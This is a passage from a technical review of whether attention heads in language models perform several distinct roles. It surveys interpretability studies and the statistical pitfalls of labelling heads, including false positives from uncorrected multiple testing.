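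where $d$ is the length of the value vectors, $p$ is the number of binary places in their entries and $\ell$ is their maximum norm.

The proof starts from the attention weights. If larger numbers get more attention, the smallest number in the list contributes little to the average, so its value vector has to stand out from the others. If larger numbers get less attention, the same problem arises for the largest number. A theorem by Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that any assignment of weights contains a long subsequence that either rises or falls, so one of the two tasks imposes many constraints on the value vectors.

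With two heads, one for each task, value vectors of length $\lceil 8 \ln M \rceil$ with whole-number entries are enough. For $M = 100{,}000{,}001$ and a list of at least 20,003 numbers, this length is 148, while a single head with the same precision and norm would need at least 2,172.

The difference matters less at ordinary sizes. For a head with value vectors of length 64, ten binary places and a maximum norm of 8, the left-hand side is 896, so the theorem doesn't rule out one head doing both tasks for lists of up to about 1,800 numbers. The theorem also assumes exact answers and linear classifiers.

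A single head, however large, cannot do certain pairs of tasks together. Hsu and Xu discuss an earlier result on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. A linear classifier can compute XOR from two facts, whether both bits are 1 and whether at least one is. One head can supply either fact, but computing XOR takes two heads. A single head's outputs for 01 and 10 lie on the line between its outputs for 00 and 11, and no linear classifier can separate the middle of a line from both ends.

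These results apply when a head must do both jobs at the same position. They don't restrict a head like the one in the example, whose roles start from different tokens.

### Reading roles from a head's weights

Researchers could reverse the example, decomposing a trained head and reading its roles from the pieces, only if the singular vectors match the features the model uses. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested this in a toy model where the features could be observed directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its head had to attend from tokens with one particular feature to tokens with another. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, and the corresponding vectors pointed along those two features. The alignment held in a larger model with 100 features and 20 such pairs.

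They also proved that, for a single pair, the alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions and approximate when they overlap little. If the same holds in real models, a few pieces should account for most of each attention score, and they found this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Even so, the pieces are not a list of roles. Both rules in the example have strength 5, and when singular values are equal the decomposition is not unique. The same matrix, divided by 5, is also

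$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{verb}} + e_{\text{close}})(e_{\text{noun}} + e_{\text{open}})^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_{\text{verb}} - e_{\text{close}})(e_{\text{noun}} - e_{\text{open}})^\top$$

Each of these pieces mixes the two rules, although the head behaves exactly as before. Franco and colleagues gave their 20 pairs different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, so their experiment did not cover ties in strength. A single role can also need many pieces. For example, an induction head has to match "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X" for every token X.

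Ahmad and colleagues used this decomposition on GPT-2 small. They learned a mask that scaled each piece of each head and MLP, and trained it to switch off as many pieces as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. With about 9% of its pieces left on, the model's accuracy at completing sentences with the right name fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined the pieces of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) that the sparse mask kept. This head helps copy the name into the answer. One piece separated names from action words such as "went", another responded strongly to names, especially at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that the head performs several independent computations. But the first two pieces both help to find names, and the third may only reflect where the head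 attends by default, so all three could belong to one role. The sparse mask is causal evidence that a small set of pieces is nearly sufficient for the task. The descriptions of individual pieces are based on inspection, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not established what each one causes.

### Roles spread over several heads

A role may also be spread over several heads in a layer, with each of those heads contributing to several roles. This is called attention superposition.

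Suppose two heads each give half their attention to a useful token and half to an irrelevant one. Both write $g$ for the useful token. For the irrelevant token, the first head writes $n$ and the second writes $-n$. Their outputs are $\tfrac12 g + \tfrac12 n$ and $\tfrac12 g - \tfrac12 n$, which add up to $g$ because the $n$ terms cancel. Together the heads do one job, but a researcher who looked at either alone would see it attending to two tokens and might assign it two roles.

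*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such operations by training a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce that layer's output. The replacement, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, has far more heads than the original layer, but only a small fraction of them contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and the 64 most active produce the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, and 128 are active. Each small head reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so it can do much less than an ordinary head.

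About 25% of the learned units were spread over several original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M does induction only for the word "you". It corresponds almost equally to two heads in layer 5, both of which do induction.

The 25% is a share of learned units, which are often narrower than roles. Each unit has only one output direction, so a role that copies many different words is split across several units. He and colleagues list separate induction units for "ve", for surnames and for abbreviations, which a researcher would normally count as one induction role. The units are also not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a QK circuit. They share because making the QK circuits smaller hurt performance.

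In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared two versions of a similar method on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. One version let each learned feature combine the attention patterns of several heads, and the other restricted each feature to a single head. The single-head version needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They treated this preliminary result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

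Still, in 2026 Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. By their standard, a behaviour counts if it is hard to make out in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. Two induction heads that both help predict "you" don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself.

Researchers can get clearer answers by choosing the computation in advance. A factored process generates a sequence from several hidden parts that change independently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained models on a factored process with five parts.

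Tracking the parts jointly would take $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, but the models in *Transformers learn factored representations* came to store each part separately, in a space of about two dimensions at right angles to the other parts' spaces.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that such a model does not always give each part its own heads. Some heads specialised in one part, some worked together on one part, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the process, the number of heads available and the course of training.

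The reason is that heads add their outputs together. What a layer moves from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$\sum_h A^{h}_{ij}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, x_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. To predict well, the model needs the right total in each part's space, and many different divisions of labour give the same total. The paper therefore measures attention for each space, combining the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write there. This measure can reveal an exact, predicted computation even when the individual heads look uninterpretable.

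The jobs in this experiment are independent by design, so a head that does several of them can't be explained as doing one broader job. The sequences are artificial, though, and the result doesn't show how often heads in language models do several independent jobs.

### Early evidence from language models

Head 1.4 of a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs was one of the first heads that researchers studied for multiple roles. In 2023 they collected its attention weights on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, about five million rows, one per position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row. The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens. Many rows fit none of the behaviours, including about 87% of those from two kinds of indented line break.

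This classification rests on inspection, but the researchers followed it with an ablation. They wrote prompts that elicited three of the behaviours, then forced the head to attend only to the start marker at the position where the behaviour occurred:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
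| Attending from one line's indentation to a deeper one | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the preceding few tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the model uses one head in three ways, at least on prompts written for the purpose. The researchers did not report the same test on other heads, so we can't tell whether head 1.4 was unusually important.

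*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found a head with several roles in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. Successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". To see what else the strongest successor head did, the team took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average and looked at the cases where the prediction got worse.

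Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit in those cases. The head also helped complete acronyms, copy earlier tokens and predict later items in a sequence other than the immediate successor. Another 28.7% of the benefit fit none of these descriptions.

The ablation shows that the head helped with these predictions. The team then used rules to sort the cases, which is weaker evidence about what the head was doing. For example, a case counted as an acronym if the acronym's last letter matched the first letter of the word the head attended to most, and some matches will occur by chance. Still, the clearest examples, such as predicting "AP" after "access points (", are hard to explain as succession.

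Gould and colleagues note that the two jobs can conflict. After "the First Limited Corporation", the text might continue with "Second" or "FLC". If the head attends to "First", its single OV circuit writes the same vector in both cases, so other parts of the model have to determine which continuation fits.

### The estimate that 90% of heads have several roles

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The team trained one on the outputs of each attention layer, taken before $W_O$ mixes the heads, so they could cut each feature's vector into 12 slices, one per head. They scored how much feature $i$ belongs to head $k$ by the relative size of its slice:

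$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The researchers read the ten highest-scoring features for each of the 144 heads. In 14 heads, all ten seemed closely related. The other 130, or about 90%, appeared to have at least two roles.

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot prove that a head has only one role. The autoencoder learns far more than ten features per layer, and a second role may appear only further down the list. Suppose 10% of a head's features belong to a second role. A random sample of ten would miss that role $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. The top ten are ranked by score rather than sampled at random, so they could consistently miss a role that the head shares with other heads, because each of that role's features would have a low score. The autoencoders also miss part of what the layers do. Replacing a layer's output with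 the autoencoder's reconstruction kept between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to prediction.

The method can also wrongly count a head with one role as having several, because a single feature that looks unrelated to the others is enough to change the result. If a reader independently misjudged 5% of related features as unrelated, a head with one role would be classified correctly only 60% of the time. Features that look unrelated can also be instances of one general behaviour, as Luger and colleagues suspect of a head that helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions. Kissane and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "at least" 90% of heads have several roles, but the method can overcount these heads, so it doesn't establish a minimum.

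They did test one head without relying on the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest average effect on both tasks.

This is causal evidence that the head contributes to two very different tasks. If all 12 heads were equally likely to come first, a head chosen in advance would lead both rankings by chance only 1 time in 144. But heads are not equally important, and a head that mattered for almost every task would also lead both. A third task on which head 10.2 had little effect would have helped rule that out.

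Comparisons between tasks give a different impression from the 90% estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the components that mattered for more than one task were overwhelmingly MLPs, while attention heads were mainly specific to one task. Both findings could be right, because a head's other roles may belong to tasks nobody tested, but the estimate would be more convincing if tasks often shared heads.

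### Evidence from 2026

Luger and colleagues' HeadVis study contains the cleanest recent example of one head doing several jobs. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The team examined the head's attention on a broad sample of text and found two more behaviours. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends from later to earlier parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

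A head can process different tokens in the same way, so the team checked whether this one treats the three cases differently. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the most and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. They labelled the clusters with fixed rules about the tokens, so the analysis could not influence the labels. Few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three behaviours.

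All of this evidence comes from inspection. Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the head has several roles, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses and report no ablation of the three behaviours. The clusters show that the head's activations differ from case to case, but not that the model relies on the difference. They propose replacing the head with three heads, each with one behaviour, to test whether the three together reproduce the original. They also haven't determined whether other heads share these roles.

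Even the simplest of the three behaviours, linking the two parts of a year, was narrower than the attention patterns and features involved had suggested. They pointed to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each one in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, intervened on attention directly. They studied translations that depend on earlier sentences, such as the choice of a German pronoun for "it", which must match the gender of an earlier noun. For a chosen head and relation, such as pronoun to noun, they forced 99% of the head's attention onto the target. They then measured how often the model preferred the correct translation to versions with one wrong word. Testing every head with every relation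 would have taken too much compute, so they used gradients to pick the most promising pairs. They covered 50 combinations of model, language and grammatical phenomenon across four models.

Each model had at least one "general-purpose" head, which improved accuracy on different phenomena and languages when forced to follow different relations. Forcing one of these, head 18-6 in EuroLLM 1.7B, to attend from the pronoun to the noun's position in the translation raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, from 83.14%. The results for two of the four phenomena, formality and inflection, were not statistically significant.

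The 99% experiments are causal, but they test only whether the model would perform better if a head attended more to a relation. Forcing the attention bypasses the QK circuit, so an improvement shows that the head's OV circuit can pass on useful information from several kinds of token, but not that the head normally attends to them. For instance, an OV circuit that passes on grammatical gender could help with several relations while doing a single job.

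Some heads attended strongly to a relation, yet accuracy barely changed when Maka and colleagues set that attention anywhere between 1% and 99%. They suspect that other heads provide the same information.

Forcing a head to attend to one token also reduces its attention to others, and the effects of these two changes can be hard to separate. In one test, EuroLLM 1.7B had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Forcing head 20-12 to attend to either name strengthened the model's preference for the correct one. If the head simply copied what it attended to, forcing it to attend to the wrong name should have weakened that preference, so part of the gain may have come from reducing its attention to other tokens.

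## When do two behaviours count as two roles?

Two behaviours count as two roles if the head handles them separately. In practice, the head must show each behaviour on inputs where the other would produce a different output, and researchers must be able to remove one without damaging the other. Few published examples meet both conditions. Researchers also disagree about whether heads are the right units to assign roles to, and the number of roles depends on how finely one divides the model.

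### Three explanations for two labels

Suppose a head passes the tests for two roles. There are three possible explanations:

- The head does two jobs, like the hand-built head that links verbs to subjects and closing brackets to opening ones.
- The head does one general job that looks different in different texts. A head that copies whatever content is relevant could pass both a test for answering multiple-choice questions and a test for naming the sentiment of a review.
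- The head does one job and the two definitions overlap, as the local and syntactic sieves do.

The difference between two jobs and one general job can lie in the QK circuit. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be features of the attending token, "about to answer a multiple-choice question" and "about to name a sentiment". Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be features of the attended token, "correct answer" and "sentiment label". If all four are at right angles, a head with two jobs could have

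$$\frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{d_k}} = 5\,a_1 b_1^\top + 5\,a_2 b_2^\top$$

and a head with one general job could have

$$\frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{d_k}} = 5\,(a_1 + a_2)(b_1 + b_2)^\top$$

In ordinary text, $a_1$ occurs with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$. The head with two jobs and the head with one general job both give these pairs a score of 5, so we can't tell the heads apart from such text, however much of it we have. They differ only when a token with $a_1$ could attend to a token with $b_2$. The head with two jobs gives that pair a score of 0, and the other gives it 5. A real head might give it 2, so the number of jobs would be a matter of degree.

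Four kinds of test can help to separate the explanations:

| Test | Two jobs | One general job | Overlapping definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inputs where the definitions predict different targets | The head follows each definition in its own setting | The head follows a broader rule | The head follows only one definition |
| Remove one behaviour | The other survives | Both weaken | Both weaken |
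| Split the head into parts | Each part does one job, and together they reproduce the head | The dividing line is arbitrary | One part is enough |
| Apply what was found in one setting to the other | It fails | It works | It works |

### The answer-selection head

Luger and colleagues faced this problem with a head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that the head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. But when they looked at a broad sample of texts, none of those that activated the head most was a multiple-choice question.

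Principal component analysis had separated the behaviours of the line-width head, but it showed one continuous cloud for this head. The team then split this head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, using a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. In all three cases, a feature at the attended token marked some content as relevant, a feature at the attending token indicated that the model was about to produce that content, and the OV circuit copied it.

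The features were different in each case. For example, the multiple-choice feature on the query side was never active together with the sentiment feature on the key side, so ordinary text couldn't show whether the head would link them.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and looked for other features that $W_K$ maps to nearby vectors. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, and the query matrix does the same for features on the query side. If $W_K b_1 \approx W_K b_2$, every query gives the two features about the same score, as in the formula for one general job.

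Closeness alone would be weak evidence, because the features came from a set of 10 million and some will be close to any given feature by chance. If keys had 128 dimensions and the mapped features pointed in random directions, the nearest of 10 million would have a cosine similarity of about 0.44, compared with about 0.09 for a typical pair. But chance doesn't explain why the nearest features share a theme. The line-width head is also a useful contrast, because the features closest to one of its year features were all about years.

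Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description of the role that is precise enough to check every example in a dataset for exceptions. "Copies relevant content" excludes very little, and a vague enough description can make any set of behaviours count as one role. A general role is convincing only if its description also predicts where the head will not attend.

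### Inputs that separate the definitions

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied two kinds of copying that usually occur together. A token induction head attends to the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to the end of the next word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. When the next word is a single token, both heads should attend to it. But Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", so a token head should attend to "window" and a concept head to "ane".

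Feucht and colleagues ranked the heads in four models by how much each raised the probability of the right continuation, once for token copying and once for concept copying. The two rankings had few top heads in common. Heads that ranked high for token copying mostly attended to the next token, while those that ranked high for concept copying mostly attended to the end of the word.

Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b was one exception. It ranked third for token copying but also attended to the ends of words, including "ane". Overlapping definitions can't explain this, because the two targets were different tokens. The head could still have two jobs or one general job. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. As with the sieve score, an average can't show whether the head divides its attention between the targets or switches from one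 to the other.

Luger and colleagues used specially written sentences to test a different head, which attends between places and people. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid, so it does not seem to link teams to their players. They then wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. At least in these sentences, the head therefore attends less to members of the same group than to outsiders. Many of its examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit this rule, so the rule may describe only part of what the head does.

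### Removing one behaviour and sparing the other

Feucht and colleagues also removed the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect literal copying. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but didn't affect the tasks about meaning. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b.

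Removing either group did not affect how well the model copied ordinary English words, because it can copy them by either route. A researcher who tested only this task would have concluded that neither group was needed.

These results show that the model can do one kind of copying without the other, but they come from comparing groups of heads. Ablating all of head 11.2 would remove everything it does, so it could not show whether the head has one role or two. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise notes that ablating a whole head shows that it matters, but not which function it serves.

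To separate behaviours in one head, researchers have to intervene inside it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a way to do this and applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents. It trains them so that only a few are necessary on any input and the others can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. A head's attention score then becomes a sum over pairs:

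$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} s_{ij}^{(c,c')}$$

where $c$ is a subcomponent of the query matrix and $c'$ is one of the key matrix.

One head in this model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a query subcomponent needed on 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent needed on 99.8%. The head also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This behaviour uses the same query subcomponent but a different key subcomponent, needed on only 16% of tokens.

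Ablating the shared query subcomponent can't separate the two behaviours, but the researchers could subtract the contribution of a single pair. When they subtracted the previous-token pair, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. They also computed the attention that the punctuation pair would produce alone. This is good evidence that the two behaviours have separate causes within one head. The measurements cover only attention, so they don't show whether the model's predictions depend on the two behaviours separately.

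### Splitting a head into parts

Luger and colleagues propose splitting the line-width head into three heads, which would be a more complete test. The split is harder than it sounds because each new head needs its own softmax.

Splitting the hand-built head into one head per rule, each with its own part of the OV circuit, can change the output. In "( dogs bark )", the original head writes only $0.007\,g_2$ about brackets at "bark". After the split, the bracket head has no match at "bark", so its scores are all 0 and it attends equally to the three visible tokens. One of them is the opening bracket, so the head writes $0.333\,g_2$, about 50 times as much as before. To reproduce the original, each new head would need a resting position for when its rule doesn't apply.

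The test needs a rule for when to stop dividing a head, because it is also not enough for the parts to reproduce the head. For example, one could split a copying head into a part for words that begin with A to M and a part for all other words. The two parts would reproduce the head, but nobody would say it had two roles.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a stopping point for dividing a mechanism into smaller parts. Their training switches on even the parts that are supposedly unnecessary. If a method split one mechanism into many narrow parts and used only one at a time, switching on the others would produce a total output that is too large and points in the wrong direction, so training discourages such splits. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of their main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, a common method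 that learns features to stand in for a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. So far, only results from small models support this stopping point.

### Does a finding transfer?

Researchers who study a task with different inputs often find different parts of a model, and conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for each kind of input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this inference by keeping the task the same and varying only how common its words were in the model's training data. The model saw five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and had to predict the target.

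They used four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled words by their frequency, with three independent datasets for each condition. For each dataset, they extracted a circuit from each of five Pythia models, making 75 circuits. A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and MLPs that is enough to produce most of the model's performance. The extraction algorithm removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

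The circuits seemed to be specialised by frequency. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands (a proportion of 0.385 compared with 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B). Circuits for rarer words were larger in every model except the smallest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones.

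To find out whether the extra connections did anything specific to their band, Makou and colleagues started from a core of connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean accuracy gain on the other conditions}}{\text{accuracy gain on the original condition}}$$

A value of 1 means the connections help as much on the other conditions as on their own. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three extractions for their condition. The researchers call structural differences without matching differences in function "phantom specialization".

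They also moved the model's internal state at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the moved state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

A small advantage on the original condition remained, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points, and was statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced signals with zeros and was not significant when they used averages. This evidence is weak, because zeros reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little to detect, and averages gave a larger estimated advantage in the three largest models, 4.8 to 6.9 points. A small amount of real specialization is still possible.

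As a positive control, the team tested whether the method could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task where the first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six models, the team confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Transfer efficiency between the two rules was −0.056, so the method detects separate mechanisms when they use different components.

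A smaller replication tested whether the models chose "is" or "are" correctly when another noun stood between subject and verb. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. After correction for multiple tests, only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage on the original band (1.9 points).

In the copying task, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and was more likely to miss smaller ones. It covered one family of models and mainly one extraction algorithm, although a second algorithm gave similar results.

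### What the circuit results mean for single heads

Makou and colleagues' results suggest caution about labels that depend on the dataset. A head that appears in a circuit for rare words but not in one for common words doesn't necessarily have a role specific to rare words. The algorithm may have selected one of several routes that work equally well, and another run might select a different one.

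But the results don't show that each head has only one role. The task required the same copying in every condition, so there was no second role to find. The method also treats each head as a whole and makes one decision about each connection for all positions in the text. If a head played two roles through the same connections, its circuit would still transfer perfectly. The two mechanisms in the positive control used different types of component, so the control did not test whether the method could detect two mechanisms in one head.

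A head can also carry different information without changing its role. Makou and colleagues cite work in which a name-copying head kept that role while the signals inside it changed with the wording of the prompt.

To apply the transfer test within a single head, such as the answer-selection head, researchers could find the directions it uses for multiple-choice questions, remove them, and test the model on sentiment classification. If performance fell as much on sentiment classification as on multiple choice, the two behaviours would probably belong to one role.

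However, a part of the model may transfer between tasks only because every task needs it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits for six tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 0.7 points with one extraction method and 5.4 points with another. Ablating components that appeared in only one of two tasks' circuits usually harmed the other task just as much. Addition was the exception, because ablating its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

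In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads belonged to all six circuits. One mostly attended to the first token, and the other two attended to whatever tokens were relevant to the task. That looks like one general job, although the evidence is preliminary.

### Heads or smaller parts?

Some of these difficulties arise because a head may be the wrong unit to study. Researchers can keep heads as the unit and list each head's roles, or replace them with features or subcomponents that ideally have one role each.

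The best argument for keeping heads as the unit of analysis is that they are real parts of the model. Everyone who studies GPT-2 small finds the same 144 heads, whereas learned features depend on the method and its settings. Whole components also recur more reliably. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a median of 88.6% of the components in the circuit for a single prompt also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. The figure was 3.9% for individual MLP neurons and only slightly higher for learned features in Gemma-2-2B. MLPs made up much of the component circuits, and nearly all of some, so the 88.6% doesn't describe heads alone.

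A whole head can also keep together a job that smaller units split up. Low-rank sparse attention, for example, splits up induction. Luger and colleagues point out that two other existing methods share this limitation. If the answer-selection head does have a single role, such a method could make it appear to have hundreds of roles.

A drawback of using heads as the unit of analysis is that their boundaries may not match those of the computations. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied in their model, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head. Ablating one query subcomponent reduced attention to recent tokens across the layer. Someone listing roles head by head would record this as several previous-token heads and miss their common cause.

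The best argument for units smaller than a head is that they can describe a computation that crosses several heads and separate computations within one head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* takes a step in this direction by using a language model to write a separate explanation for each of the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. But the method is designed to produce several explanations per head, so getting them is not evidence that a head has several roles.

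Using smaller units doesn't settle how to count roles, either. The heads that Bushnaq and colleagues linked through previous-token attention seem to read mostly different information from that token and write it in different directions, though the measured differences from chance were weak. This is one behaviour spread over several heads if we judge by attention, but it could be several behaviours if we judge by what the heads write.

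Luger and colleagues take a middle position. They study heads because nobody can yet reliably identify the better units they stand in for, and they expect those units to look roughly like heads. On their account, the line-width head would be split into three units, while the answer-selection head would remain one.

Smaller units also greatly increase the number of candidate roles. The layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. Testing every pair would take 720 tests for each role on the list, in one layer of a very small model.

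## How many false roles does testing without correction produce?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling, a task meant for human volunteers. They tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks of space that a scanner measures, for a change in signal while the photographs were on the screen. Sixteen voxels passed with a p-value below 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

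The fish was dead, so all 16 were false positives. By chance, about 8 of the 8,064 tests should pass at that threshold. The team had smoothed the images, which helps explain the excess, because neighbouring voxels then shared the same noise and tended to pass together. In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues add that they did not adjust for the similarity between successive images, which can make p-values too small. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed error rate of 25%.

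Uncorrected tests of attention heads can go wrong in the same way. If none of BERT's 144 heads had any of nine roles, testing every head for every role at the 5% level would produce about 65 false labels on average. But the actual number depends heavily on the null hypothesis. Pande and colleagues' tests of four roles probably produced only about two false labels.

### Counting false labels

If each test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive with probability $\alpha$, and $m$ of the null hypotheses are true, then

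$$\text{expected false positives} = \alpha m$$

Testing 144 heads for four roles takes 576 tests, so at the 5% level we would expect 28.8 false labels if no head had any of the roles. With nine roles, there would be 1,296 tests and 64.8 expected false labels. Each real role lowers the expected number slightly, because a test of a real role cannot give a false positive.

The formula holds whether or not the tests are independent, but dependence changes how much the number of false labels varies. With 576 independent tests, that number would usually fall between 18 and 39. If the tests tend to succeed together, as neighbouring voxels did in the salmon, one sample of texts might give almost no false labels and another many more than 39.

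The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. A single test avoids a false positive with probability $1-\alpha$, so for $m$ independent tests

$$\text{FWER} = 1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

The chance of at least one false label is 0.37 when one head is tested for nine roles, and it passes one half at 14 tests. For one role tested across 144 heads, it is 0.9994. At least one false label is practically certain in a full table of heads and roles, so it is more useful to estimate how many there are.

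Larger models have many more heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model of conventional design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a newer family of open models, its largest member has 61 layers of 128 heads:

| Model | Heads | Expected false labels, four roles | Expected false labels, nine roles |
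|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 144 | 28.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 1,024 | 2,304 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,808 | 1,562 | 3,514 |

These numbers are again for tests at the 5% level with no real roles. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, researchers would also have to redefine some roles, because the model compresses older text into entries that each stand for 4 or 128 tokens. A head can't attend to a single token inside such an entry.

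A stricter threshold helps, but no fixed threshold suits every model. Testing for nine roles at a threshold of 0.001 would produce 1.3 false labels in BERT and 70 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Bennett and colleagues made the same objection to brain-imaging studies that used the same uncorrected threshold whether they tested 15,000 voxels or 45,000. Many of those studies also ignored clusters below a minimum size, but Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which pure noise nearly always produced a significant cluster under similar rules.

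### False second roles

Claims about multi-role heads are especially vulnerable, because a single false label can turn a head with one role into an apparent multi-role head. Suppose a head has no role and takes nine independent tests at the 5% level. It gets no label with probability $0.95^9 = 0.630$ and exactly one with probability $9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^8 = 0.299$. The probability of two or more is therefore

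$$1 - 0.630 - 0.299 = 0.071$$

In a model with 144 such heads, about 10 would appear to have several roles.

A head with one real role needs only one false label from the other eight tests, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.95^8 = 0.337$$

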